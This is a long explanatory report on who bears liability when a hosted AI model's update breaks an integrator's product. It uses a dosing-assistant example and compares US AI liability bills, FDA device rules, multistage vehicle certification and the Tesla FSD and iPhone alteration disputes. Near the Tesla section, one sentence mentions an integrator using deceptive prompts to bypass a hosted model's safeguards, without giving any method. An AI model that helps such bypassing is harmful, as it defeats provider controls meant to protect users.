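A hosted model arguably meets the first condition, since an integrator can't use it until some software sends it requests. The second is much harder to meet, because most wrappers are harmless and the provider has no particular reason to think the next one will be dangerous. The Court also observed that the company making the finished product usually understands the combined risk better than a parts maker, who may not know where a part ends up. That suggests the integrator should warn carers, though the Court left open that a parts maker might sometimes have to warn them as well.

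### What the AI bills would change

Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and US courts have not settled whether software is a product. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, explains that courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability, but that recent decisions have allowed product claims against software and AI systems to proceed.

Several bills would settle the question. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, in 2025, though Lanphear thought it unlikely to pass in that form. In Maryland, Delegate Grammer introduced House Bill 712, *Civil Actions*, which covers AI product liability, on February 2, 2026. In Illinois, Senator Rachel Ventura introduced Senate Bill 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, on February 5. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published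 the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislatures to adopt. The wording below comes from the bills as introduced, and legislatures often amend bills.

In the bills, a "developer" designs or produces an AI system and a "deployer" uses or operates one. In the Senate and state bills, a company that substantially modifies a system also counts as a developer. The table compares how the bills treat a change made by someone other than the original developer.

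| Bill | What change counts | Date for judging the developer | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate, S. 2937 | A deliberate change by a deployer that the developer had not "authorized or reasonably anticipated" and that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design | When the product "left the control of the developer" | The developer escapes strict liability if the change alone caused the harm; the deployer becomes liable as a developer |
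| Maryland General Assembly, HB 712 | A "material and substantial change", not defined | When the product "left the developer's control" | The deployer may be liable in the developer's place |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 3502 | A "material and substantial change", not defined | When the product "left the developer's control" | The deployer is liable as a developer, less any share that others caused |
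| Future of Life Institute, model bill | A material change in the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks that the developer could not reasonably foresee | "At the time of release or last update" | The person who made the change counts as the manufacturer for the harm it caused |

Reed-Prentice won under New York's alteration defence even though it knew its customer was cutting the gates. Under the Senate bill, a change the developer reasonably anticipated would not count as a substantial modification, so Reed-Prentice would probably have lost that defence. Makers of general-purpose models would find it particularly hard to argue that they hadn't anticipated a change, since they sell their models for customers to adapt.

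The Future of Life Institute's draft goes further by listing changes that can never count as substantial, including "routine fine-tuning", prompt engineering, retrieval augmentation and any modification that the developer should have known its release would enable. The developer must also prove that a substantial alteration took place and that it was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm to carry legal responsibility. Courts would divide the loss between liable companies based on each one's causal contribution, its part in the defect, its access to information about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. The last two factors could conflict, because a provider usually knows more about its model's behaviour, while an integrator is usually closer to the injury.

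The Maryland and Illinois bills are less carefully drafted. Neither defines a "material and substantial" change, although both exclude uses the developer intended. Read literally, both would require an injured person making a design claim to prove that the developer had accounted for foreseeable uses. This is presumably a drafting error, since such proof would help the developer. Under the Maryland bill, courts would presume a product safe if its developer had tested it, reduced foreseeable risks and disclosed them, and deployers with a suitable risk policy would get a similar presumption. The bill also rules out the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

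### A hosted model never leaves its developer's control

Under three of the four bills, the developer's liability depends at least partly on when the product left its control. That moment is easy to identify for a machine, or for a model whose weights an integrator has downloaded, but a hosted model never leaves the provider's control because it stays on the provider's computers.

If the Senate bill's definition is taken literally, no change to a hosted model could then count as a substantial modification, because there would be no date for judging what the developer had anticipated. The same wording could hurt the injured person. To win a failure-to-warn claim under any of these three bills, they would have to prove what the developer knew, or should have known, when the product left its control.

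A court would probably choose a substitute date, and the choice could decide the case. If it chose the day the provider first offered the model, the dosing patient's claim would concern a version that wrote "0.5 mg" and did no harm. If it treated each new version as a new product, it would examine the version that wrote ".5 mg" and what the provider knew on the day of the update. By then the wrapper existed, and the provider knew that customers built such software. A court could even treat each reply as a separate delivery, which would require the provider to act on everything it had learned before that reply, including complaints from the day before.

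Treating each update as a new product fits the reasoning in *Robinson* best. Cooke limited the maker's duty partly because a maker should not have to track its machines through the whole chain of distribution. A hosting provider, by contrast, has an account for every customer and can contact them all before it changes the model. It may also see the integrator's instruction to give doses in milligrams. It would not see the wrapper's search pattern, which runs on the integrator's side, so it controls the model without knowing everything about the product.

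The Future of Life Institute's draft adopts roughly this solution by referring to the "last update", and the EU's new liability rules address the problem through the manufacturer's continuing control. The institute's draft does not define "update", which leaves some doubt about smaller changes, such as when a provider alters the safety filters around a model without releasing a new version.

### The dosing assistant under US law

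If the court treats the assistant as a product, the patient's simplest claim under existing state law would be against the integrator. The integrator could have built a safer wrapper. Like the plastic shield on the digging machine, the wrapper it sold failed under conditions its designer should have expected, since base models change regularly.

The integrator might raise the alteration defence itself, arguing that it supplied a safe assistant and the provider then altered it. The argument has some force, because the provider did make the later change. But Plastic Jewel knowingly defeated a safeguard, whereas nothing suggests that the provider meant to interfere with the wrapper. The integrator also chose to build on a model that somebody else could replace. As in the forklift case, a court could say that the later change was part of the product's design.

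The provider could not easily use the defence against the patient, because the defence protects a maker whose safe product somebody later made dangerous, and here the wrapper came before the version that caused the harm. The provider's better argument is that it supplied a sound component. Whether it owed a warning would depend on what it knew about the new format and whether it knew that customers' software was reading doses.

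Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would first ask whether the wrapper was a substantial modification. It probably was not, unless the provider had neither allowed nor expected the model to be used for medical dosing. The wrapper deliberately changed how the model's output was used, but the provider must have anticipated that customers would write software to read replies. The update could not qualify either, because the definition covers only changes "by a deployer", and the provider made the update as the developer.

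Even if the wrapper did qualify, the provider would gain little. The bill excuses a developer only from strict liability, and only for harm "solely caused" by the modification. An interaction failure is by definition partly caused by the update, so the exception could never apply. The patient could still claim that the provider designed the model carelessly or failed to warn.

The patient would still have to prove a case against the provider. A design claim normally requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An obvious alternative is to write a zero before the decimal point, but the provider would dispute that a general-purpose model was unsafe without it. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the circumstances if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. Lanphear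 doubts that anyone can say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, whose results depend on its training, its safeguards and the request. The integrator would find it harder to explain away a tenfold error in a dosing product.

The integrator would answer for the finished assistant as its developer, even if its wrapper was too ordinary to be a substantial modification. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces" an AI system, and the assistant is such a system. The provider would answer for the base model. The home-care agency would not be liable merely for using the assistant under licence, but it could be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

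The bill is unclear about how much each company owes if both were at fault. It makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally makes each company liable for the whole loss, but "portion" suggests that each owes only its own share. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the court puts 30% on the provider. The patient could collect $100,000 from the provider on one reading and $30,000 on the other. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, describes joint and several liability without mentioning portions, which favours the larger figure. The difference matters most if the integrator cannot pay, because the patient would lose the other $70,000 on the narrower reading.

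## Who answers for a medical device that someone else has changed?

The lawsuits over altered machines all began with an injury. Medical device regulators act earlier, by deciding which company must show that a changed device is still safe. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise many devices before anyone may sell them. Hospitals often hire outside firms to repair pumps, scanners and endoscopes, so the FDA needed a test for when a repairer has changed a device so much that the repairer should take on a manufacturer's duties.

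### Servicing and remanufacturing

The FDA's guidance *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (May 2024) distinguishes servicing from remanufacturing. Servicing is repair or maintenance that returns a device to its original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications, for its original use. Remanufacturing is any act that significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. The guidance does not bind companies, but the definition of a remanufacturer comes from a federal regulation. The FDA kept that definition when new quality rules took effect on February 2, 2026, according to its web page *Remanufacturing and Servicing Medical Devices*.

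The FDA classifies a firm by what it did to a particular device, not by what the firm calls itself, so a company can be a servicer on one job and a remanufacturer on the next. The agency found that firms often confused the two. In 2018 it reviewed complaints and reports that blamed poor servicing for injuries and deaths, and concluded that most of them involved remanufacturing.

For physical changes, the guidance leads a firm through a series of questions:

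1. Has the intended use changed significantly, for example because a single-use device is now reusable? If so, the work is likely remanufacturing.
2. Has the work changed the way people sterilise, clean or control the device, the principle it works on, or the type of energy it uses? The FDA generally treats such changes as significant, so this too is likely remanufacturing.
3. Does the work add, remove or change a part that touches body tissue, directly or through a fluid or gas? If so, is the material still safe for the body, and do the cleaning instructions still work?
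4. Does the work add, remove or replace any other part, or change its size or performance? If so, does the device still meet its specifications?
5. Does a risk assessment find any other new or altered risk, or any other change in the specifications? If so, is the change significant? Bypassing an alarm or another safety feature probably is.

A change is significant if it takes the device outside the original manufacturer's specifications, introduces a new risk or significantly alters an existing one. Improvements count as changes. The firm must also consider the combined effect of everything it has done to the device, and the FDA advises it to record its reasoning. In one example, a workshop sharpens a surgical drill for the first time and restores its original size and cutting angle, which is not remanufacturing. Repeated sharpening that has worn the protective coating off another drill's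 cutting surface is remanufacturing.

Two other examples start with the same cracked endoscope lens. In one, the repairer fits a lens from a different supplier. Tests show that it has the same material and optical properties as the original and that the usual cleaning method still works, so the repair is not remanufacturing. In the other, the repairer uses a lens from the endoscope's own manufacturer, but from a different FDA-cleared model that produces better images. This is remanufacturing, because the repaired endoscope no longer has the imaging specifications of the device that was legally on sale.

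An integrator that replaces its base model with a newer one is in much the same position as the repairer with the better lens, because a better model can still make the integrator's product worse.

### Why software gets a list instead

The FDA tells firms not to use these questions for software. Traditional statistical methods cannot determine the probability that software will fail, and a change in one place can affect the rest of the program. The guidance instead lists activities that are probably not remanufacturing, including installing updates that the original manufacturer provides or authorises, running diagnostics, checking for viruses, and returning the software to an earlier configuration. Many other software changes probably are remanufacturing.

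For example, a technician who installs the manufacturer's patch on a microscope for examining eyes is not remanufacturing it. A firm is remanufacturing a device if it adds remote control that lets customer service staff move the device or make it deliver energy, or if it adapts a device designed for Windows to run on Linux.

In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2024), policy analyst Katelyn Bittleman explained that the agency believes software changes it has not reviewed in a marketing submission are most likely remanufacturing, so it was easier to list the exceptions. Upgrades from the manufacturer are on the list, but even these leave some doubt. When a manufacturer asked about refitting its own used devices with a cleared upgrade, Angela Krueger of the FDA called "upgrade" a bit of a "trigger word" that suggested remanufacturing.

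The dosing assistant would probably be a medical device, since it tells a carer how much medicine to give a particular patient. If so, the home-care agency would not be remanufacturing it by installing a new version from the integrator, but it probably would be if it connected the assistant to a pump that delivered the dose automatically.

The list does not help the integrator when the provider releases a new model, because it covers updates from the device's manufacturer, which is the integrator. The provider made only the model inside the device, so the integrator cannot assume a new version is safe for the assistant just because the provider issued it.

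In its recent discussion of AI devices, the FDA leaves responsibility for the finished device with the company that sells it. A lawyer might argue that the provider becomes a remanufacturer when it changes the model inside a working product, since the definition covers "any other act" that significantly affects a finished device, but the FDA has not taken that approach.

### What a remanufacturer must do

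A remanufacturer has broadly the same duties as the original manufacturer. It must register with the FDA, list the device under its own name and run a quality system, unless the device is exempt. It must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. If it corrects or withdraws devices to reduce a health risk, it must report that too. It must also put its own details on the label and revise the instructions and warnings to match its changes.

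Before starting the work, the remanufacturer must obtain any marketing authorisation the device requires. Most low-risk devices need none. For most moderate-risk devices, the remanufacturer files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval based on scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness.

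Firms that only service devices do not have to register, and most of these duties do not apply to them. The original manufacturer can hire another firm to work on its devices, but the manufacturer stays responsible for meeting the legal requirements.

The FDA also found that firms sometimes remanufacture devices by accident because they lack the instructions to restore them properly. It encourages manufacturers to publish each device's main specifications, the tests it should pass and its software version, but does not ask them to reveal trade secrets.

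### Declaring changes in advance

Makers of AI devices often want to retrain their models after sale, and filing a new submission each time would be slow. The FDA lets them use a predetermined change control plan instead. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

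Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

A plan for the dosing assistant might state that the integrator will move to newer versions of the same model. Before each move, the integrator would test the complete product, because the error appears only there and testing the model alone would miss it. The test would use thousands of sample prescriptions, including many doses below 1 mg, and the integrator would adopt the new version only if the screen showed the right dose every time. The assessment of effects would cover the danger of misread numbers.

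The plan covers only the changes it describes. If the integrator wanted to switch to another company's model or extend the assistant to newborns, it would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether it needed a new submission.

Another rule limits how far devices can drift from what the FDA reviewed. If a company filing a 510(k) compares its product with an older device that has a change control plan, it must use the version from before the planned changes, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version itself.

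These plans suit a company that trains its own model and decides when to change it. They are harder to use with generative AI. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a generative AI device can change through its model, instructions, retrieved documents or safety filters, and its maker may struggle to specify all of these changes in advance. An integrator that builds on a hosted model can promise to test every new version, but it cannot describe a change that the provider has not yet announced.

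### When the model belongs to another company

Device makers have long used software written by others, such as operating systems. According to the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, first issued in 1999, a device maker that uses such software gives up control over how it develops but remains responsible for the continued safety and performance of the device. If a supplier issues an update, the device maker has to find out how it affects the device.

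In its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked on August 18, 2026 how this should work for generative AI. The paper sets no policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything the paper mentions. But it starts from the position that the device maker must evaluate the finished device. A good result for the base model, which the paper calls a foundation model, is not enough.

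The amount of evidence could depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that advice on adjusting a patient's insulin ranks high, even though the software only gives information. The dosing assistant would probably rank high too, especially if the carer lacks the training to spot a tenfold error.

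The FDA also asked how device makers should handle changes to another company's model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from only documenting the change in the maker's own quality system to getting the FDA's authorisation before introducing it.

Prior authorisation would be difficult with a hosted model, because providers sometimes give only weeks' notice and an FDA review usually takes months. Unless the provider kept the old version running, the integrator would have to suspend its product or use a model that the FDA had not yet authorised.

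The integrator also has to know that the model has changed. According to Covington, the FDA asked what contracts and technical controls could help. Innolitics had already asked the agency in October 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect unexpected changes a cloud company made to a model. Such a test would find only the faults it was designed to detect, and patients could use the new version for most of a day before the next test.

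Once the maker knows about a change, it could repeat the tests it ran before the device went on sale and compare the results. Innolitics lists ten areas that the FDA proposes for testing. One covers doses based on weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values. Another covers whether the device gives consistent answers when users repeat or reword a question. Both tests would be useful for the dosing assistant if the testers checked the number on the carer's screen.

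The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics favours this because a study before sale tests only one version of the model. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, doubts that the agency will do it, noting that it has offered a similar exchange before and has been reluctant to make it in practice. Monitoring also has a limit for a product like the dosing assistant, since the first sign of trouble may be an overdose.

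### What the device maker cannot find out

Companies that build on another firm's model may be unable to answer some of the regulator's questions. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee recommended that makers of generative AI devices report how consistent a device's results are, how often it makes errors or invents information, and how it performs under stress. The committee recognised that this could be difficult when the device relies on a third party's model, and thought that information about the model's training data might be important in such cases.

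The agency's discussion paper suggests a voluntary "master file" to fill the gap. The provider would send the FDA confidential details of its model, including known weaknesses, test results, safety filters and any promise to give notice of updates. A device maker could then cite the file, with the provider's permission, when applying for authorisation. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compared this to the FDA's system for drug ingredients, which lets the maker of a gel capsule keep its recipe secret from its customers.

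A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe. Hall Render notes that the provider would not have to show the file's contents to the device maker, so the FDA could know about a weakness that the device maker did not. Providers may not file at all, and Innolitics points out that the paper itself recognises their "limited incentive to disclose".

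RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the discussion paper. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health-care providers asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That argument protects doctors, but it does not settle how the integrator and the model provider should share that work.

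An integrator can reduce its dependence on the provider by giving the model less to do. Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc device that uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, however, found no sign that the agency had authorised any generative AI device. The two accounts may differ on whether a device with a fixed protocol counts as generative AI. If ordinary code calculated and displayed the dose, an update to the model could still confuse the conversation, but it could not misplace the decimal point in the dose.

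### The European counterpart

Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a company or person takes on the manufacturer's obligations by changing a device's intended purpose, or by modifying it in a way that may affect its compliance with the regulation. Selling the device under their own name usually has the same effect. The EU test for modifications looks stricter than the FDA's, which requires a significant change.

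MDCG 2020-3, guidance by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of experts from the EU's member states, gives more detail on software. Its scope is narrower, covering devices still on sale under certificates from the EU's older device laws. These devices can no longer be sold under those certificates if the manufacturer significantly changes their design or purpose. The guidance treats a changed algorithm, a new software architecture or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but generally not a bug fix or a security update.

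By that standard, replacing the model in the dosing assistant would probably be significant, because the model functions as an algorithm. A provider might describe the same update as routine maintenance. The EU's AI Act has its own rules on changes a company declares in advance, and separate laws govern compensation for injured patients.

### Comparing a model with its specification

The FDA's questions about physical changes work because the repairer can compare the replacement part with a specification. An endoscope lens has a specified focal length, and the repairer can measure whether the replacement matches it. A general-purpose model has no specification for how it will write a decimal, so nobody can show that the new version of the dosing model fell outside it.

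Lenz identifies a related gap in the FDA's discussion paper. Device makers normally write down what a product must do and base the pass marks for their tests on that. The paper does not explain how to do this for a generative AI device, whose answers vary. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing.

The integrator can still write a specification for its own product. It could require the dose on the screen to match the prescription and test every new version of the model against that rule. This would have caught the error in the dosing assistant, but it would not catch a change in something the integrator had never thought to specify.

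The integrator could also compare the old and new versions' answers directly, which might reveal unexpected changes, but it needs access to both versions. The FDA's list of acceptable software work assumes that a firm can return a device to an earlier configuration if something goes wrong. A hospital can do this if it has kept a copy of the old software, but an integrator using a hosted model can do it only until the provider switches the old version off.

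## What do disputes over altered cars and repaired phones show?

Owners often fit other companies' parts to their cars and phones, or install software the maker never approved. The maker may then refuse a repair, or send an update that is incompatible with the altered product. These disputes are usually about money or a device that no longer works, so the alteration defence from injury cases rarely comes up. The rules instead cover who must prove the cause of a fault, what warning the maker must give, and what it still owes the owner of an altered product.

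### Who must prove that the part caused the fault

In the United States, the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 governs written warranties on consumer products. A company may not make its warranty depend on the customer using a particular brand of part or service, unless it supplies that part or service free (US Code, 2010). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can grant an exception if the company shows that its product works properly only with the named part and the FTC finds that the exception is in the public interest.

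The FTC's interpretation of the Act, in eCFR's *Prohibited tying*, puts the burden of proof on the company. A carmaker cannot cancel a warranty because an independent garage serviced the car. It can blame damage on an unauthorised part and refuse to pay only if it "can demonstrate" that the part caused the damage. If an owner fits heavy custom wheels and the radio and a wheel bearing later fail, the carmaker must repair the radio, and it can refuse to replace the bearing only with evidence that the wheels wore it out.

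Companies do not always follow the rule. SEMA News (2021), published by a trade association for makers of car accessories, reports complaints that dealers void warranties when they find custom wheels, whether or not the wheels caused the fault. TechPowerUp's *United States FTC Cracks Down on Predatory Warranty Conditions* reports that FTC staff sent warning letters to six sellers of cars, phones and game consoles about their warranty conditions. The FTC (2015) explains that customers can use a company's own dispute procedure or sue.

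The Act protects buyers of consumer products, so it would not govern a contract between an integrator and the provider of a hosted model. The two companies could still copy the Act's burden of proof into their contract. The provider would then have to pay for a fault in its model unless it could prove that the integrator's modification caused the fault.

That would help an integrator whose wrapper had nothing to do with the fault, but it would not settle the case of the dosing assistant. The overdose was an interaction failure, so each company could easily prove that the other's change was a cause. The FTC's interpretation does not cover failures that need both causes, and it does not require a maker to design its next product to work with other companies' parts.

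### Vehicles built in stages

For many trucks, buses and ambulances, one company builds the chassis and another adds the body and equipment. American law requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but the chassis maker does not know what the finished vehicle will look like, and the company that finishes it is often too small to run crash tests.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, took decades to find a workable way to divide responsibility among the companies that build a vehicle. An appeals court overturned its early rules in the 1970s and held that each company should certify its own part of the work. In 1990 another court rejected a steering-column standard for the finishing companies, because most could neither test for compliance nor rely on the chassis maker's certificate. NHTSA adopted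 the present system (Federal Register, 2005) after negotiations that included truck makers, body builders and fleet managers.

The chassis maker must supply an incomplete vehicle document with every chassis, containing one of three statements for each safety standard. eCFR's *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages* gives the wording and the first two vehicle examples below, and the third example comes from NHTSA's explanation of the rule. The last column shows what a similar document for the dosing assistant's base model might contain.

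| Statement | Vehicle example | Possible equivalent for the base model |
|---|---|---|
| The finished vehicle will comply if nobody alters certain parts | Windscreen wipers, if nobody alters the wiper components | Replies will arrive in a fixed data format if the integrator leaves the format setting alone |
| The finished vehicle will comply under stated conditions | Air brakes, if the loaded vehicle's centre of gravity is no higher than nine feet, its axles are not overloaded and nobody alters the brakes | Doses will have a zero before the decimal point if the instructions ask for one |
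| The maker cannot determine compliance and promises nothing | Crash protection, on a chassis with no cab | No promise that the dose on the carer's screen is right |

GM's *Master Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021) contains the same types of statement. Even the third type is useful, because the finishing company learns from it what it must check itself.

For each standard, the finishing company either certifies that it followed the chassis maker's document or takes responsibility for compliance itself, according to US Code's *Certification of compliance*. If it follows the document, it can rely on the chassis maker's engineering without repeating the tests. The chassis maker is responsible for the document's accuracy, for unchanged parts, and for the finished vehicle to the extent that the finishing company kept to the document's conditions.

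NHTSA illustrated the division of responsibility with a school bus. The company that builds the shell specifies certain passenger seats, which come with special hardened fasteners. The fasteners go missing, the finishing company uses hardware-store bolts instead, and the seats fail a safety test. NHTSA would ask whether the finishing company had still followed the document. If it had used the right fasteners, but the shell's maker had forgotten the reinforcing plates under the floor, the shell's maker would be responsible. In both cases, an investigator can compare what each company did with what the document required.

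A company that alters a finished and certified vehicle before its first sale has a similar duty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it must check that the vehicle still meets the standards and add a label with its own name and the date, leaving the original label in place. Painting the vehicle or fitting easily attached parts such as mirrors does not trigger this duty.

A business that modifies a customer's vehicle after the first sale has no duty to certify it. NHTSA can fine a business that knowingly disables required safety equipment, but it cannot make the business recall the vehicles it worked on. The agency knew that some companies avoided certification by waiting to modify vehicles until customers had taken delivery.

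#### Where the companies disagreed

The truck makers International and Freightliner objected that they could not foresee everything a later company might do to a chassis. The finishing companies complained that chassis makers often wrote conditions so narrow that nobody could follow them and still do useful work. Their trade associations asked NHTSA to require reasonable guidelines. The agency refused because "reasonable" was too subjective to enforce and because nobody would buy a chassis that could not become a lawful vehicle.

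A model provider would face less commercial pressure to write generous conditions, because most of its customers do not need a promise about doses. It could choose the third type of statement for every medical use and lose few sales.

The finishing companies also asked for an extra year to comply whenever a chassis maker introduced a new model, because the change could force them to repeat their tests. NHTSA refused and left the timing to the companies, although it gave them an automatic extra year to meet new safety standards. In 2006, NHTSA declined to reopen these rules.

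A chassis does not change after delivery, and its document identifies it by vehicle identification number. The company that finishes the vehicle can choose to meet the standards in force when the chassis was made, when the vehicle was finished, or on a date in between. A similar document for a hosted model would be useful only if it referred to one dated version. The provider would need to issue a new document with each update, early enough for integrators to test against it.

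#### Who runs the recall

If the companies cannot agree who should recall a defective vehicle, the finishing company must do it and can then seek repayment from the chassis maker. NHTSA considered choosing the company in the best position to run each recall, but dropped the idea after the chassis makers objected. It noted that the last significant dispute of this kind was before 1990. It also thought the existing rule encouraged finishing companies to buy from solid suppliers, since a cheap foreign supplier might be impossible to pursue.

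Under this approach, the dosing assistant's integrator would have to warn the home-care agencies and fix the product at once, even if it blamed the provider. Patients' safety would then not depend on how quickly the two companies settled their dispute.

### Updates sent to cars

Cars now receive software over the air, so a carmaker can change a vehicle years after selling it. Many countries, including those of the EU, apply UN Regulation 156, which came into force in 2021, but the United States does not.

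Under the regulation, a carmaker must have an approved system for managing software updates. Before it issues an update, it must work out whether the update affects anything regulators approved, or adds or enables functions the car did not have at approval. It must also check that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the cars that will receive it. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The carmaker must also be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for and which functions it will change.

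The words "last known" limit the check, because a carmaker can test an update against the configurations in its records but not against a device that an owner has fitted without telling anyone. The provider in the dosing example likewise could not see the wrapper's search pattern. If the integrator had given the provider sample replies that its wrapper could read, the provider could have used them to test the update before releasing it.

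#### Tesla and the unlocking devices

Tesla sells a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives the car while the driver supervises. In early 2026 regulators in many countries had not approved it, so Tesla's software kept it locked there. Some owners bypassed the lock with small devices that cost about €500 and plug into the car's internal network. According to Carscoops, such a device can make the car behave as if it were in a country that allows FSD. Teslarati cites reports of more than 100,000 such modifications in China alone.

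In April, Tesla began finding these cars and switching off their driver assistance remotely, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*. Some owners who had paid for FSD lost it permanently. Tesla told owners by email that they were "100% liable for any accident that occurs" while using a device. It also said it might refuse to honour the warranty even for damage the device had not caused.

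That position is the reverse of the American warranty rule in the Magnuson-Moss Act, but the act does not apply to the reported cases, which were in Europe, Asia and Turkey. EU law also makes a blanket refusal difficult. Under the EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods, a fault that appears within a year of delivery is generally presumed to have existed at delivery unless the seller proves otherwise.

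In *Tesla remotely disabled the €6,200 FSD feature I had used for months*, Hernas describes paying €6,200 plus tax for the package on a 2025 Model Y and using one device to turn on FSD before Tesla had enabled it locally. On April 8 a remote configuration update removed the whole package, not just the locked feature, so the car also lost its ability to stop at traffic lights and stop signs, which had worked for months. By Hernas's account, two service centres confirmed that the car was under warranty but refused to restore the features, even though Hernas had removed the devices and FSD had since become legal where the car was registered.

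Hernas argues that the device only sent commands the car already supported. Tesla considers such devices a cybersecurity threat. Electrek thought Tesla was entitled to disable unapproved software on public roads, but was troubled by its power to remove paid features without the owner's consent. Turning off an unapproved function is easier to justify than removing lawful functions the owner has bought.

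Tesla may also have owed owners earlier notice. Under Regulation 156, a software update includes changes to configuration settings, so the regulation may cover the change that Hernas describes. Owners reportedly learned of that change only afterward. However, the regulation sets conditions for approving vehicles, which national authorities enforce, and it does not give individual owners a claim for a refund.

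Tesla may have softened its position since then. Basenor's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), published on an accessory seller's blog, reported in August that some owners had regained FSD, but its evidence was a post on the social network X.

Schock (2026) reports in *Schwarzfahrer* that Seoul police referred 80 Tesla owners to prosecutors for bypassing the lock with home-made or imported devices. The owners face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, although police knew of no resulting accidents. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* reports that suspects had exchanged tips on concealing the activation logs.

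An integrator that uses deceptive prompts to bypass a hosted model's safeguards would be in a similar position to these owners, and would have little ground to complain if the provider cut off its access.

### The iPhone update of 2007

The first iPhone worked only on AT&T's network in the United States. Within months, owners were using unofficial programs to unlock it for other networks. On September 24, 2007, Apple warned that many of these programs caused "irreparable damage" to the phone's software, that a modified phone would probably become "permanently inoperable" after a future update, and that its warranty would not cover such failures.

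Apple released the update three days later, and some unlocked phones stopped working. Apple denied that it had meant to disable them. As with the dosing assistant, the failure required both the unlocking and the update, since the unlocked phones had worked before the update and unmodified phones worked after it.

Owners sued Apple and AT&T that October, mainly over the companies' exclusive arrangement. They also claimed that the update was a trespass on their property and broke computer misuse laws. In July 2010 the federal court in northern California rejected these claims, reasoning that owners who had voluntarily installed the update could not say Apple had acted without authorisation. The court later sent the competition claims to arbitration. It therefore never decided whether Apple should have made the update safe for unlocked phones.

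The argument that the user chose to install the update would help only some model providers. An integrator that moves its product to a new version after testing has chosen the update, much like an iPhone owner who pressed "install". If the provider redirects an existing model name to a new version, the integrator has installed nothing, so its consent would have to come from the contract it signed when it opened the account. An integrator that switches because the old version is about to shut down falls somewhere between these two cases.

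Apple's warning was also unusually specific. The company identified the modification, described the likely result and told owners how to avoid it. The dosing integrator would learn much less from a provider's general statement that outputs may vary between versions.

### Error 53

Some owners of later iPhones and iPads had an independent repair shop replace a cracked screen or a faulty home button. The home button contained a fingerprint sensor that Apple had paired with the rest of the device. A repaired phone could work for months until its owner updated Apple's operating system. The software then checked the pairing, showed "Error 53" and left the phone unusable.

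Apple first defended the check as a security measure. In February 2016 it apologised, said the check was a factory test that should never have affected customers, and released software that revived the phones. It also offered to reimburse people who had paid for replacements. The fingerprint sensor still did not work on phones with an unofficial button. This restriction was narrower than disabling the whole phone, and it kept most of the protection the check was meant to provide.

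In June 2018 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Apple's US parent company to pay A$9 million in a case brought by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the country's consumer regulator. Between February 2015 and February 2016, Apple had told at least 275 Australian customers that they had no right to a remedy because someone else had repaired their device. The court declared that a repair by another company did not, by itself, end a customer's rights under the guarantees in Australian consumer law. After the regulator began investigating, Apple set up a programme to compensate about 5,000 affected customers.

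The penalty was for misleading customers about their rights, and the court did not rule that the update itself was unlawful. A maker in Australia can still dispute individual claims, because the guarantee of acceptable quality does not cover faults that customers cause through abnormal use. But it has to look at what happened to the particular phone instead of rejecting every altered device.

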